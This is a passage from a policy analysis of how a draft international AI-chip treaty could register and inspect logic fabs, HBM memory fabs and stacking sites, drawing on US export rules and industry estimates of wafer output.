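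A capability test avoids these difficulties but covers more sites, including some with no accelerators to report. A reasonable compromise would require a capable fab to declare its location, processes and total capacity, and to notify inspectors confidentially before it starts a wafer of accelerator dies. Fab 52 would then have to file a short form once a year and a notice if its business changed. The same would apply to the phone building at Fab 18, although the whole campus would already be under inspection.

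Which TSMC fabs can make these dies is a little unclear, because Wei also described shifting capacity flexibly between the 7, 5 and 3 nm processes. If this means that Fab 15 in Taichung, the 7 nm site, carries out some steps on 5 nm wafers, then it helps make those dies even though it could not finish one. The annex would have to specify whether it covers only the fab that runs the complete process or every fab that works on the wafer.

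### Older processes

Fab 15 probably belongs on a list of actual producers because AMD's MI350 also uses dies from TSMC's 7 nm family. Its 3 nm computing dies sit on larger 6 nm dies, which handle memory and communication, and the 6 nm process is part of that family. A duty covering "dies for accelerators" would include the 6 nm dies, while one limited to 5 nm and below would exclude them. Counting the computing dies is enough to count finished accelerators, but a complete list of sites that make accelerator parts should include Fab 15.

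Older processes can also make the computing dies themselves. Nvidia's A100, which sold widely from 2020, is a 7 nm chip with about a third of the 16-bit arithmetic performance of the 5 nm H100. The A100's predecessor, the V100, was made on a 12 nm process in TSMC's 16 nm family and has about an eighth of the H100's performance. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s.

A weaker accelerator does not need HBM either. The American foundry GlobalFoundries made Groq's first commercial chip on a 14 nm process, and the chip kept all its data in memory on the die. That memory was so small that Groq spread a single 70-billion-parameter language model over 576 chips, but the system still answered users quickly.

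A register that ended at 5 nm would therefore let a state build a large stock of accelerators of older design in undeclared fabs. Article V of the draft treaty would cover these chips once they reached a data centre, because its threshold is based on a cluster's computing power and is equivalent to 16 H100s, or about 127 V100s. But Article VI might not cover the fabs that made them.

It takes about eight V100s to match the computing power of one H100, and they draw about 2,400 watts to the H100's 700. A hidden site with the computing power of 5,000 H100s would need 40,000 V100s and more than three times as much electricity for its chips, which would make it easier to find. A state might accept this if it had no access to newer chips, but otherwise it would have no reason to. The older nodes therefore pose a smaller risk, and an annex could reasonably set lighter requirements for the fabs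 that run them.

The number of TSMC sites on the register grows slowly as the threshold extends to older processes. Outside China, TSMC has four sites at 5 nm or finer. The total rises to five at 7 nm, six at 16 nm and seven at 28 nm, the level at which the draft treaty begins to control exports of ordinary advanced chips. The number of sites owned by other companies grows faster. Intel's fab in Israel joins the list at 7 nm, since Intel 7 is a comparable process. A threshold of 14 to 16 nm adds Samsung's plants in Austin and Giheung, GlobalFoundries in New York State, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, in Tainan. At 28 nm the list would include many factories whose main customers make cars and household appliances.

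| What the register covers, outside China | Firms | Campuses |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of accelerator computing dies | 2 | 3 to 6 |
| All volume fabs in the 5 nm class or finer | 3 | 9 |
| The same, down to the 7 nm class | 3 | 11 |
| The same, down to the 14–16 nm class | 5 | At least 16 |

The top row gives a range because outsiders cannot tell which fabs fill some orders. The minimum is Fab 18, Fab 21 and one Samsung campus. The maximum adds the other Samsung campus and TSMC's two 2 nm sites.

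### The count by firm, campus and building

Counting only the campuses that can already make chips at 5 nm or finer gives the clearest total. TSMC has four, Samsung two and Intel three. This count excludes Samsung's Taylor fab and the many others that companies are still building or equipping.

Buildings are harder to count. Fab 18 contributes eight if all its phases are running, and Fab 21 contributes one. According to TrendForce, in February Fab 22 had one building in volume production, another in trial production and a third mostly built, while the third and fourth buildings at Fab 20 were still under construction. TSMC reported in October that several phases across the two sites were increasing their output. Both accounts are consistent with counting two or three buildings at Fab 22 and one or two at Fab 20. Samsung's lines probably occupy two to four buildings, and Intel's occupy three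 if the connected halls in Oregon count as one.

| Firm | Campuses | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 4 | 12 to 14 |
| Samsung | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Intel | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 17 to 21 |

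## Separating accelerators from phone and PC chips in the same fab

HBM and CoWoS lines make parts almost entirely for accelerators, so their total output is close to a count of accelerator parts. A leading-edge logic fab's accelerator output is harder to declare because most of the fab's wafers become phone, PC and networking chips. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon use for all their accelerators. Even an accurate total for Fab 18 would therefore reveal little about accelerators. The fab would have to split the total by product, and inspectors would have to check that split on lines that process accelerator wafers alongside others.

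### The accelerator share of logic wafers

Epoch AI estimates accelerators' share of fab output by comparing the wafers they need with the wafers fabs produce. It derives the number of accelerators sold from company revenue and shifts those sales back to when the fabs made the parts. It then adds accelerators that companies had built but not sold. For example, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI divides the accelerator portion by the estimated cost of building one accelerator. It uses die sizes and yields to convert the total into wafers. Because nearly every input is uncertain, Epoch AI repeats the calculation with values drawn from a range and reports the median.

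Two Epoch AI publications put the four designers' share of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025 at 10 to 12%. The 12% estimate assumes that fabs make the logic 16 weeks before sale, while Epoch's methodology assumes 10 weeks and gives about 10%. The longer lag gives a higher share because the same accelerators are compared with an earlier year of production, when fabs made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers instead of about 3.8 million. Both publications put the designers' share of HBM at around 90% by value.

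The published figures for CoWoS look further apart. The 12% analysis puts the four designers' share of 2025 capacity at over 90%, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts it at roughly 80 to 85%. They differ mainly because they cover different months. In the first quarter of 2025, when packaging was scarce, the four took 99% of capacity. TSMC then expanded, and their share stayed between 83 and 86% for the rest of the year. The lower figure covers only the months after the expansion, and the methodology's average for the whole year is 87%. The 12% analysis starts its year about eight weeks early, so it includes the end of 2024, when the designers used nearly everything TSMC could package. It also handles inventory differently.

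Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, before Rubin moved Nvidia's main product to 3 nm, and Epoch AI expects accelerators' share of logic wafers to rise. Packaging capacity gives a rough idea of the increase. Epoch AI puts CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, about 43% more than a year earlier. If accelerators' use of logic wafers grew at that rate and total logic output stayed flat, their share would be about 16%. Individual buildings could differ widely from this average, and a phase of Fab 18 that TSMC had assigned to Rubin might make little else.

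### What one per cent could hide

Epoch AI's table for the last quarter of 2025 lists 445,000 wafers at 3 nm and 640,000 at 5 nm worldwide, a total of 1,085,000. Suppose the four designers used 11% of these wafers, and 1% of the rest carried B300 dies even though the fabs had recorded them as phone or PC wafers. As in the earlier B300 example, each wafer has room for 60 dies and 95% of packages succeed.

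| Step | Half the dies work | 85% of the dies work |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for the four designers | 119,000 | 119,000 |
| All other wafers | 966,000 | 966,000 |
| 1% of the other wafers | 9,660 | 9,660 |
| Working dies | 290,000 | 493,000 |
| Finished accelerators | 138,000 | 234,000 |

The 11% is an annual share, so this quarter's share may have been somewhat different. The other wafers also include some legitimate accelerator wafers, because Epoch AI does not track designers such as Microsoft.

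Even the lower result is enough accelerators to fill 1,900 racks of 72. They would also need 1.1 million HBM stacks and about 4% of the quarter's CoWoS capacity, so packaging plants make a useful second check. The same diversion is less than 1% of the logic fab's output, and outside estimates are too coarse to reveal it. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output for that quarter differ by 15,000 wafers.

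A dishonest fab could hide accelerators without mislabeling any wafers, by declaring all 119,000 accelerator wafers but understating how many dies worked. If those wafers all carried B300 dies, each percentage point of hidden yield would conceal about 71,000 working dies, enough for 34,000 accelerators. Four points would conceal about as many accelerators as the diverted wafers in the lower case would produce. The fab would therefore have to declare its scrap, and inspectors would have to either watch the fab destroy it or test a sample.

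### Telling the wafers apart

Each chip design has its own set of masks and a product code that the fab uses to track its wafers. An annex could require the fab to register every mask set as "accelerator" or "other" and report how many wafers it exposed with each. A fab could enter B300 wafers under a phone chip's code, so inspectors would have to compare the pattern on a sample wafer with the registered mask. They could do this without understanding the circuit, but someone would first have to establish that the registered design was what the fab said it was.

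Die area is easier to check because the grid of dies is visible on the wafer, and an inspector could tell an accelerator wafer from a phone-chip wafer with a ruler. A B300 die fills the 26 by 33 mm mask field, so about 60 fit on a wafer, compared with about 600 phone processors of roughly 100 square millimetres each.

Die size does not reliably separate accelerators from other chips, because PC graphics cards and network switches also use very large dies, and an accelerator does not have to. AMD builds the MI350 from eight computing dies, each not much larger than a phone processor. A rule based on area would have to specify which dies in a package to add together. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the country's export controls on chips, counts the area of every layer when logic dies are stacked, but does not count HBM.

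Multiplying a die's area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre gives an estimate of its transistor count. Each B300 die has 104 billion transistors, while Apple's A17 Pro, a 3 nm phone processor from 2023, has 19 billion. PC chips fall in between. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion, so a threshold low enough to catch accelerators will also catch some laptop chips. Like a test of die area, this test misses accelerators made by combining small dies in one package.

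Lot records are the best protection against wafers being diverted or falsely recorded as scrap. Fabs move wafers in lots, usually of 25, and software logs each machine a lot visits, how many wafers drop out and where the rest go. The records also give inspectors a list to sample from. The 966,000 other wafers in the example would make up about 38,600 lots. If 1% of those lots held accelerator wafers, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If only 0.1% did, they would have to open about 3,000 for the same chance.

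This calculation assumes that the fab cannot influence which lots the inspectors open, and that they recognise an accelerator wafer when they see one. The records are therefore most useful together with masks or die area. They also reveal the most about the fab's business:

| Method | What it reveals about customers | What it reveals about yields |
|---|---|---|
| Mask sets and product codes | Designs in production, launch dates, order sizes | Nothing directly |
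| Die area | Size of unreleased chips | Little, unless the inspector knows the process's defect rate |
| Transistor count | Rough class of unreleased chips | Nothing |
| Lot records | Order sizes, priorities, delivery dates | Scrapped wafers, and working dies if test results are attached |

### Commercial secrecy in a mixed fab

A mixed fab's customers compete with one another. If AMD saw Nvidia's wafer starts, it would learn Nvidia's schedule and roughly how many accelerators Nvidia planned to sell. The same records would include Apple's unreleased phone processors, even though Apple has no accelerators on Epoch AI's list and would gain nothing from the inspection.

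Yields are commercially sensitive because they determine cost. At Epoch AI's median price of $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer, a working B300 die costs about $620 if half the dies work and $360 if 85% do. A customer who knew another customer's yield could use it to bargain, and a rival foundry could tell how far TSMC could cut prices.

Inspectors can do without some of this information. A fab could use coded customer names and keep the key on site, where inspectors could read it but not copy it. It could also file two totals, one for accelerator wafers and one for everything else, and keep the lot records on site. But totals protect customers poorly when there are few of them. If Nvidia were the only accelerator customer at the Arizona fab in some quarter, the fab's accelerator total would reveal the size of Nvidia's order. To avoid this, TSMC could publish one figure for all its sites and give the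 site figures only to inspectors.

A foundry may not know what kind of chip it is making. Contracts can forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and the finished chip's performance can be hard to work out even from the file. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave both reasons when it decided to rely on the process node, which a fab knows, and the transistor count, which the fab and the packager can establish together.

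### The US foundry due-diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due-diligence rule, took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from the end of that month. The United States had restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but fabs had relied heavily on what customers told them about a chip's performance. In 2023 the bureau had told fabs to treat a chip as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It later found that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die below the limit and have an OSAT build it into a package that exceeded the limit.

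The 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. A fab or packaging company (OSAT) that exports a logic chip must presume the chip is a controlled data-centre AI chip if it was made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, which most foundries adopted at about that node. The exporter must then follow the licensing rules for such chips unless it can overcome the presumption. The presumption covers phone processors as well as Nvidia's GPUs, but it applies only to fabs and packaging companies, not to companies that export finished phones.

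A fab or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is approved or authorised. The initial list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country, has no ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and agrees to supply information for the fab's reports.
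- The fab packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved OSAT packages the chip and gives the same attestation. The initial list had 24 companies, including ASE and Amkor as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

The transistor count is estimated as each die's area times the transistor density of its process, summed over all the dies in the package. Until 2027, the limit is 30 billion transistors with or without HBM. From 2027, a package without HBM may have up to 35 billion, and from 2029 up to 40 billion, while the limit for a package with HBM stays at 30 billion. Approval lets the fab accept Nvidia's own classification of its chips, but it does not exempt Nvidia's accelerators from export controls.

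For authorised designers, the fab must also send the bureau a quarterly report within about a month of the quarter's end. The report identifies the designer and includes a completed vetting questionnaire. It also gives the product name, model number if known, and quantity sold for each chip that is a controlled AI chip or that the fab must presume is one. This is close to an output declaration, and the bureau justified it much as treaty advocates justify theirs, on the grounds that few fabs can make such chips, so collecting reports from them is easier than from their many customers.

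But the fab does not have to report on approved designers, which have included Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon from the start. The reports therefore omit most of the accelerators TSMC makes.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most American chip companies, asked for several exemptions. The broadest was for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it said are unlikely to be useful for training AI. The association suggested that the bureau could limit this exemption to chips without HBM or a similar connection if it was concerned. This would remove many ordinary chips from the rule at little risk. A treaty could probably include the same exemption if it also limited the number of exempt dies in a package.

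The association also asked the bureau to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share one mask set to split the cost of prototypes. A batch usually contains a few hundred dies of each design. If the bureau refused a full exemption, the association proposed an allowance of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer per run. A B300 die could not be made this way because it fills the mask field and leaves no room for other designs, but smaller dies could. An MI350-type accelerator uses eight computing dies, so 600 dies would be enough for 75 accelerators. Customers could also order more runs, so a treaty would need a yearly limit as well.

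The association also pointed out a timing problem. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the fab needs the OSAT's attestation before it can ship the wafers. But the package does not exist yet, so the OSAT can attest only to the planned transistor count. A treaty that began monitoring at the fab would have the same problem, and would need a provisional entry for the packaging plant to confirm later.

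Smaller requests concerned a fab's own test chips and "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help the fab process the wafer evenly. Because of dummies, even a transistor count needs a definition, although a count based on area and density avoids some of the argument.

### The rule in late 2026

The presumption still applies, but for much of 2025 and 2026 companies could not be sure what followed from it. The foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau issued the same week. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, complained in August 2026 that this had created "ambiguity" about TSMC's duties towards unapproved designers outside China. His letter cited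 dies that Huawei obtained through a front company. The article says the administration shelved the foundry rule itself, but the bureau and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) both say the shelved rule was the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally withdrew the worldwide licence requirement but kept and tightened the presumption. It also added a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that designers can no longer rely on a transistor count from a fab or OSAT if they are in one of those five countries or a country that the United States already treats as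 a concern, or if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in one. They must instead be approved or authorised. According to 이, the rule is meant to stop Chinese-backed companies in South-East Asia from dividing an AI chip into dies below the transistor limit.

Authorised status will also soon be harder to keep. Under the original rule, designers would have had to apply for approval after 13 April 2026 and would have remained authorised for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time to process applications. The November rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

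### Reversing the burden of proof in a treaty

Under a treaty with a similar presumption, every wafer from a capable fab would count as an accelerator wafer until the fab showed otherwise. This suits a mixed fab because the company has the records and inspectors do not. The fab could clear most phone chips by showing their die area and where it sent them for packaging. Graphics, server and network chips would need closer checks, but there are fewer of these designs. A fab that refused to open its records would have a larger accelerator total.

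The American rule was designed to catch dishonest customers, and it relies on the fab to be honest. TSMC depends on American technology, so it has good reason to give the US government a truthful attestation. A treaty must also allow for a fab that helps its own government hide chips, so inspectors would need lot records and random samples to check the attestation. The approved lists would also be hard to carry over to a treaty. American agencies chose the companies on them, which include Boeing and Raytheon, and China would be unlikely to accept those companies' word about what a chip was for. The United States would be just as unlikely to accept the word of companies on a Chinese list that included Huawei.

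The 30-billion limit also reflects American export policy. Nvidia's V100 has HBM but only 21 billion transistors, so the limit would exclude it. A treaty meant to count such chips could presume that any package with HBM holds an accelerator, whatever its transistor count, but only the packaging plant could apply that rule.

Failing to overcome the presumption could have milder consequences under a treaty than in the American system, where the company may need a licence that the government can refuse. A treaty could require only that the fab track the wafer as if it held accelerators. This would be tolerable for a few batches of laptop chips, but less so if the treaty capped accelerator production, because each misclassified wafer would use up part of the cap. Manufacturers would then press for exemptions like those the association requested.

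The reporting exemption for approved designers would be the most harmful provision for a treaty to copy. Accepting Nvidia's own classification saves the fab work and makes little difference to inspectors, since Nvidia readily says that its accelerators are accelerators. But inspectors would still need the number of wafers, and a count without Nvidia's wafers would miss most of the total.

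## High-bandwidth memory: DRAM fabs and stacking sites

The DRAM fabs that supply HBM dies also make memory for phones, PCs and servers, so their total wafer output is a poor indicator of accelerator production. But the HBM dies then go to a stacking site, where whole lines handle only HBM. An annex would have to specify the production step at which DRAM counts as AI hardware, and the possible steps take place in different buildings and sometimes in different cities.

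### From DRAM wafer to tested stack

An HBM die is a separate product from the first mask onwards. It uses the same kind of memory cell as a PC-memory die, but its layout has room for thousands of TSVs and a much wider interface. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM dies are 35 to 45% larger than DDR5 dies of the same process and capacity, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #SK Hynix*. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to spend USD13 billion on the world's largest HBM memory* gives a figure of three to four times the size, which seems too high for dies of equal capacity.

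A fab cannot turn a half-finished HBM wafer into PC memory, but early in processing an inspector would need the mask or the product code to tell the two apart. Once the fab has etched the vias, the inspector could identify HBM with a microscope, but would have to count the vias because some server memory also has them. Samsung said in 2016 that its 8-gigabit HBM2 die had over 5,000 vias, 36 times as many as a DDR4 die of the same capacity, which would therefore have about 140.

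The machines that make HBM and ordinary DRAM are more interchangeable than the dies, because a fab can start a blank wafer as either product. Prices influence which it chooses. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share sale, cites Gartner's estimate that HBM cost more than five times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM in 2025. Gartner also expected ordinary DRAM to nearly triple in price in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which would remove much of that premium. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) cites TrendForce's account that SK hynix switched some HBM capacity to server and low-power memory in 2026, after signal problems delayed customers' approval of its newest generation, HBM4.

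After a wafer leaves the fab, a machine grinds it from about 0.8 mm thick to a few hundredths of a millimetre, until the lower ends of the vias are close enough to the surface to expose. SK hynix then stacks the dies, melts the solder between the layers and fills the gaps with a liquid moulding compound. Samsung and Micron have mostly used heat to press each die onto an insulating film.

Testing takes up much of a stacking site. For P&T7, a plant under construction in Cheongju, SK hynix plans seven floors for testing wafers and three for packaging them. Plants test wafers before stacking because one bad die can ruin a stack. They test again after stacking and sell what Micron calls a "known good stacked die".

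### Where each company makes the vias

All the suppliers form through-silicon vias (TSVs) midway through wafer processing, so this step would normally take place in the DRAM fab. SK hynix may be an exception. Its prospectus lists M15 in Cheongju as a fab for NAND, the flash memory used for storage, but TrendForce cites a Yonhap report that SK hynix had installed TSV equipment there. According to DIGITIMES, the company's head of manufacturing technology expected M15X, a new DRAM fab, to benefit from being close to M15 and its growing TSV capacity.

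M15's exact role is unclear because "TSV equipment" can mean the tools that etch and fill the vias or the ones that later expose them from the back. M15X may also eventually do more of this work itself, since TweakTown's *SK hynix HBM expansion* expected it to have both front-end and back-end equipment for HBM. In any case, a form that asked only for DRAM fabs would let SK hynix truthfully leave out a building that works on HBM wafers. The annex would do better to ask for every site that forms or exposes vias in DRAM.

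Samsung and Micron disclose less. Samsung makes DRAM at Pyeongtaek and packages HBM at Cheonan, in the neighboring province. If it follows the usual order, it forms the vias at Pyeongtaek and sends completed wafers to Cheonan for thinning and stacking. Micron makes and stacks DRAM in Taiwan, where the DRAM fab probably forms the vias too.

### The register of HBM sites

About 80% of the world's HBM comes from South Korea, according to industry sources quoted in *The HBM production map, long centered on Korea, is shifting* (Lee 2026). The register below covers volume production by the three main suppliers in December 2026. It leaves out CXMT, other Chinese makers, and SK hynix's DRAM fabs in Wuxi.

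| Firm | Front-end fabs | Stacking sites |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Icheon (M10, M14, M16); Cheongju (M15X, and M15 for TSV work) | Icheon; Cheongju |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek; possibly Hwaseong | Cheonan; possibly Onyang |
| Micron | Taichung; probably Hiroshima; possibly Taoyuan | Taichung |
| Campuses | 4 to 7 | 4 to 5 |

The total is five to nine campuses. The two columns add up to eight to twelve, but three campuses appear in both. The five that clearly belong are Icheon, Cheongju, Pyeongtaek, Cheonan and Taichung.

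The other entries are less certain because a company may announce that it makes HBM without saying which fab supplies the dies. SK hynix lists three DRAM fabs at Icheon, and TweakTown reports that the company converted part of M10 to HBM, but SK hynix does not say how its HBM output is split among the three. Its M15X fab took its first wafers early in 2026. Samsung has DRAM lines at Hwaseong that could supply HBM dies. Lee names Onyang as a place where Samsung is investing in HBM, but that does not establish whether stacking there has reached volume production.

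Lee names only Taiwan as a major HBM base for Micron. Micron's *Corporate profile* lists factories in Taichung, Tainan and Taoyuan but not what each one makes. Taichung has the strongest case for inclusion because Micron opened a packaging and test building there in 2023, partly for HBM3E, the generation used in the B300. Hiroshima makes the type of DRAM that goes into those stacks. Singapore is not on the list yet because Micron expects its HBM plant there to add supply only from 2027 (*Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025).

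### Supplier shares and market size in 2026

SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. In the previous quarter, SK hynix had 58% and the other two had 21% each.

Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. 권 reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein used Korean export statistics by province, attributing HBM exports from South Chungcheong, where Cheonan is, to Samsung and those from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi to SK hynix. Outsiders can therefore already estimate stacking output from customs records, at least while the two companies stack in different provinces.

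These estimates are rough, and analysts evidently disagree on how much HBM each company sells, even in dollars. Bernstein's growth rates of 33% and 11% imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK hynix. The market shares for the same quarter imply that SK hynix's sales were about 50% higher than Samsung's.

Estimates for the whole market also differ. The prospectus gives Gartner's figures of $33 billion for 2025 and $86 billion for 2027, which imply about $53 billion for 2026 if the growth rate is constant. In AllMind's *Q1 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*, Micron's chief executive forecast growth of about 40% a year, which would take the market from Micron's figure of $35 billion for 2025 to about $49 billion in 2026.

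Bernstein's estimates imply a higher total. If Micron kept its 18% share, they put the market at about $16 billion in the second quarter and $20 billion in the third. If the first quarter only matched the $11.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025, and the fourth only matches the third, the year's total would be about $67 billion. The three calculations range from $49 billion to $67 billion, and the later data favour the upper end.

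HBM is still a small part of DRAM. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, gives TrendForce's figure of $192.6 billion for all DRAM revenue in the third quarter. HBM revenue of $20 billion would be about 10% of that. By Gartner's figures, the share was 23% in 2025. It fell mainly because ordinary DRAM became much more expensive, so revenue share is a poor guide to how many wafers carry HBM. TrendForce estimated that 14% of DRAM capacity, or about 250,000 wafers a month, would go to HBM at the end of 2024.

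### Two tests from American export rules

US export controls already define advanced memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports to fabs that make "advanced-node" DRAM. A die qualifies if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, if it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if it has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs). The bureau separately controls HBM stacks with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

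Samsung says an HBM2 die has over 5,000 vias, well above the via test's threshold of 3,000. In 2019 it gave a figure of over 60,000 for a 12-layer stack, which is also over 5,000 per die. HBM3E has the same number of data connections as HBM2, 1,024, so an HBM3E die is unlikely to have far fewer vias. HBM4 doubles the data connections to 2,048. If each extra connection needs at least one via, an HBM4 die has more than 6,000.

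The bandwidth of a stack is the width of its interface in bits times the data rate of each connection, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Siemens (2026) gives HBM3E an interface of 1,024 bits, and AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* gives 9.2 gigabits a second per connection for the Micron version. The result is 1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8, or 1,178 gigabytes a second. A stack measures roughly 11 by 11 mm, so its bandwidth density is 1,178 ÷ 121, or 9.7. The same calculation for other memory, with approximate areas, gives:

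| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 2,816 | 150 | 18.8 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,178 | 121 | 9.7 |
| HBM2 stack in a V100 | 225 | 92 | 2.4 |
| GDDR7, for graphics cards | 128 | 168 | 0.8 |
| DDR5, for PCs and servers | 13 | 120 | 0.1 |

The HBM4 figure is based on a data rate of 11 gigabits a second per pin, which gives the 2.8 terabytes a second that Micron advertises. Errors in the stack areas hardly matter for current HBM, because an HBM3E stack would have to cover 589 square millimetres to fall to the threshold. The V100's memory is only just above the threshold, so a treaty meant to cover older accelerators should not set the limit any higher.

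The storage-density test is much less suitable for HBM. A 24-gigabit HBM die of about 121 square millimetres stores 0.198 gigabits per square millimetre, almost exactly at the limit. By TrendForce's ratio, a DDR5 die of the same capacity would measure about 86 square millimetres and store 0.28 gigabits per square millimetre. HBM's vias and wide interface take up space that PC memory uses for cells, so a density test alone would catch PC memory and might miss HBM. The bureau added the via count to catch all the DRAM it meant to cover.

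It also had to correct its other two limits, a cell area of 0.0019 square micrometres and a density of 0.288, which it had taken from an industry roadmap in December 2024. It loosened both a month later because the roadmap described a theoretical 18 nm process, and real DRAM of that class had larger cells. Drafters of an annex could avoid this mistake by measuring dies from each supplier before setting limits.

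Counting vias suits the fab, because an inspector can do it on a wafer long before the stack exists and its bandwidth can be measured. Bandwidth density suits the stacking site and also covers designs with fewer but faster connections. If the aim were to register only HBM fabs, copying the whole advanced-node definition would be a mistake, because its cell-area and storage-density tests cover most modern DRAM.

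### Which sites should declare

A rule that covered every advanced DRAM fab would be hard to evade, because these fabs are large and expensive and every HBM die has to be made in one. But about nine tenths of their revenue comes from memory other than HBM, and inspectors would have to separate HBM wafers from the rest, as in a logic fab. The rule could also bring in smaller companies, such as Nanya in Taiwan, if their processes met the American definition of advanced DRAM. It might omit M15 unless it also covered work on through-silicon vias.

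A rule that covered only stacking sites would need four or five entries and would give a more useful number. Each B300 uses eight stacks, so a count of stacks converts easily into a maximum number of accelerators. However, a fab could send some HBM wafers to an undeclared stacking site, which would need a cleanroom and specialised bonding machines but far less equipment than a DRAM fab.

Diverting even a fairly small number of wafers would matter. An HBM wafer has room for about 500 dies of 121 square millimetres. If 60% of the dies end up in good 12-layer stacks, 1,000 wafers make 25,000 stacks, enough for about 3,100 B300s. Those wafers fill only 40 standard 25-wafer lots, which would fit in a lorry. The declared stacking sites could report every figure honestly, and their reports would still leave out those accelerators.

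Declaring both ends allows a material balance, a check that the dies leaving the fab equal the dies in finished stacks plus scrap and stock. Suppose a company declares 10,000 HBM wafers and 250,000 stacks of 12 layers:

| Entry | DRAM dies |
|---|---|
| Received: 10,000 wafers with 500 dies each | 5,000,000 |
| In finished stacks | 3,000,000 |
| Scrapped | 1,750,000 |
| Added to stock | 150,000 |
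| Unexplained | 100,000 |

The unexplained dies could make 8,300 stacks, enough for about 1,040 B300s. The company might have miscounted its stock, or it might have sent 200 wafers somewhere else. Inspectors would know to ask about the discrepancy, which they would not if only the fab or only the stacking site had filed a declaration.

The largest uncertainty is in the scrap. TweakTown put SK hynix's HBM capacity at 160,000 to 170,000 wafers a month in 2025. At the lower figure and 500 dies per wafer, that is 80 million dies a month. A company that overstated scrap by one percentage point could hide 800,000 of them, enough for over 8,000 B300s. Inspectors would have to check the scrap themselves, as in a logic fab. The stacking site would also have to report how many layers each product has, since a company could hide dies it had sent elsewhere by reporting 8-layer stacks as 12-layer ones.

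Another problem is that both figures come from the same company, which could falsify them to match. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron each own their fabs and stacking sites, so the wafers usually move between them without a sale or an outside customer's receipt. Inspectors could seal wafer shipments at the fab and check them on arrival. Wafers that cross a border also leave a customs record, as wafers from Korea will once SK hynix opens its planned stacking plant in Indiana.

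Finished stacks are easier to check because the memory maker sells them to another company, and Nvidia or its packaging contractor has its own record of how many arrived. If a treaty could obtain only one declaration from memory makers, it should come from the stacking sites and be reconciled with deliveries to packaging plants. Declarations from both the DRAM fabs and the stacking sites would be better, and the extra burden would be modest if each fab declared only its HBM wafers and gave inspectors a confidential total for its other wafers.

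### Base dies from logic fabs

Through HBM3E, memory makers generally produced their own base dies on DRAM processes, but that changes with HBM4. SK hynix agreed in 2024 to work with TSMC on its HBM4 base die, TechPowerUp reported. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on its own foundry's 4 nm process. Micron kept its HBM4 base die in-house but has chosen TSMC for the next version, HBM4E.

A register of DRAM fabs and stacking sites therefore no longer covers every fab that makes part of a stack. A register of 5 nm logic fabs would not cover all the missing ones, because TSMC has offered HBM4 base dies on both 12 nm and 5 nm processes. The American via test would not cover base dies either, since it applies only to DRAM. Leaving out base-die fabs would do little harm if the register included stacking sites, but including the fabs' deliveries would help inspectors considerably.

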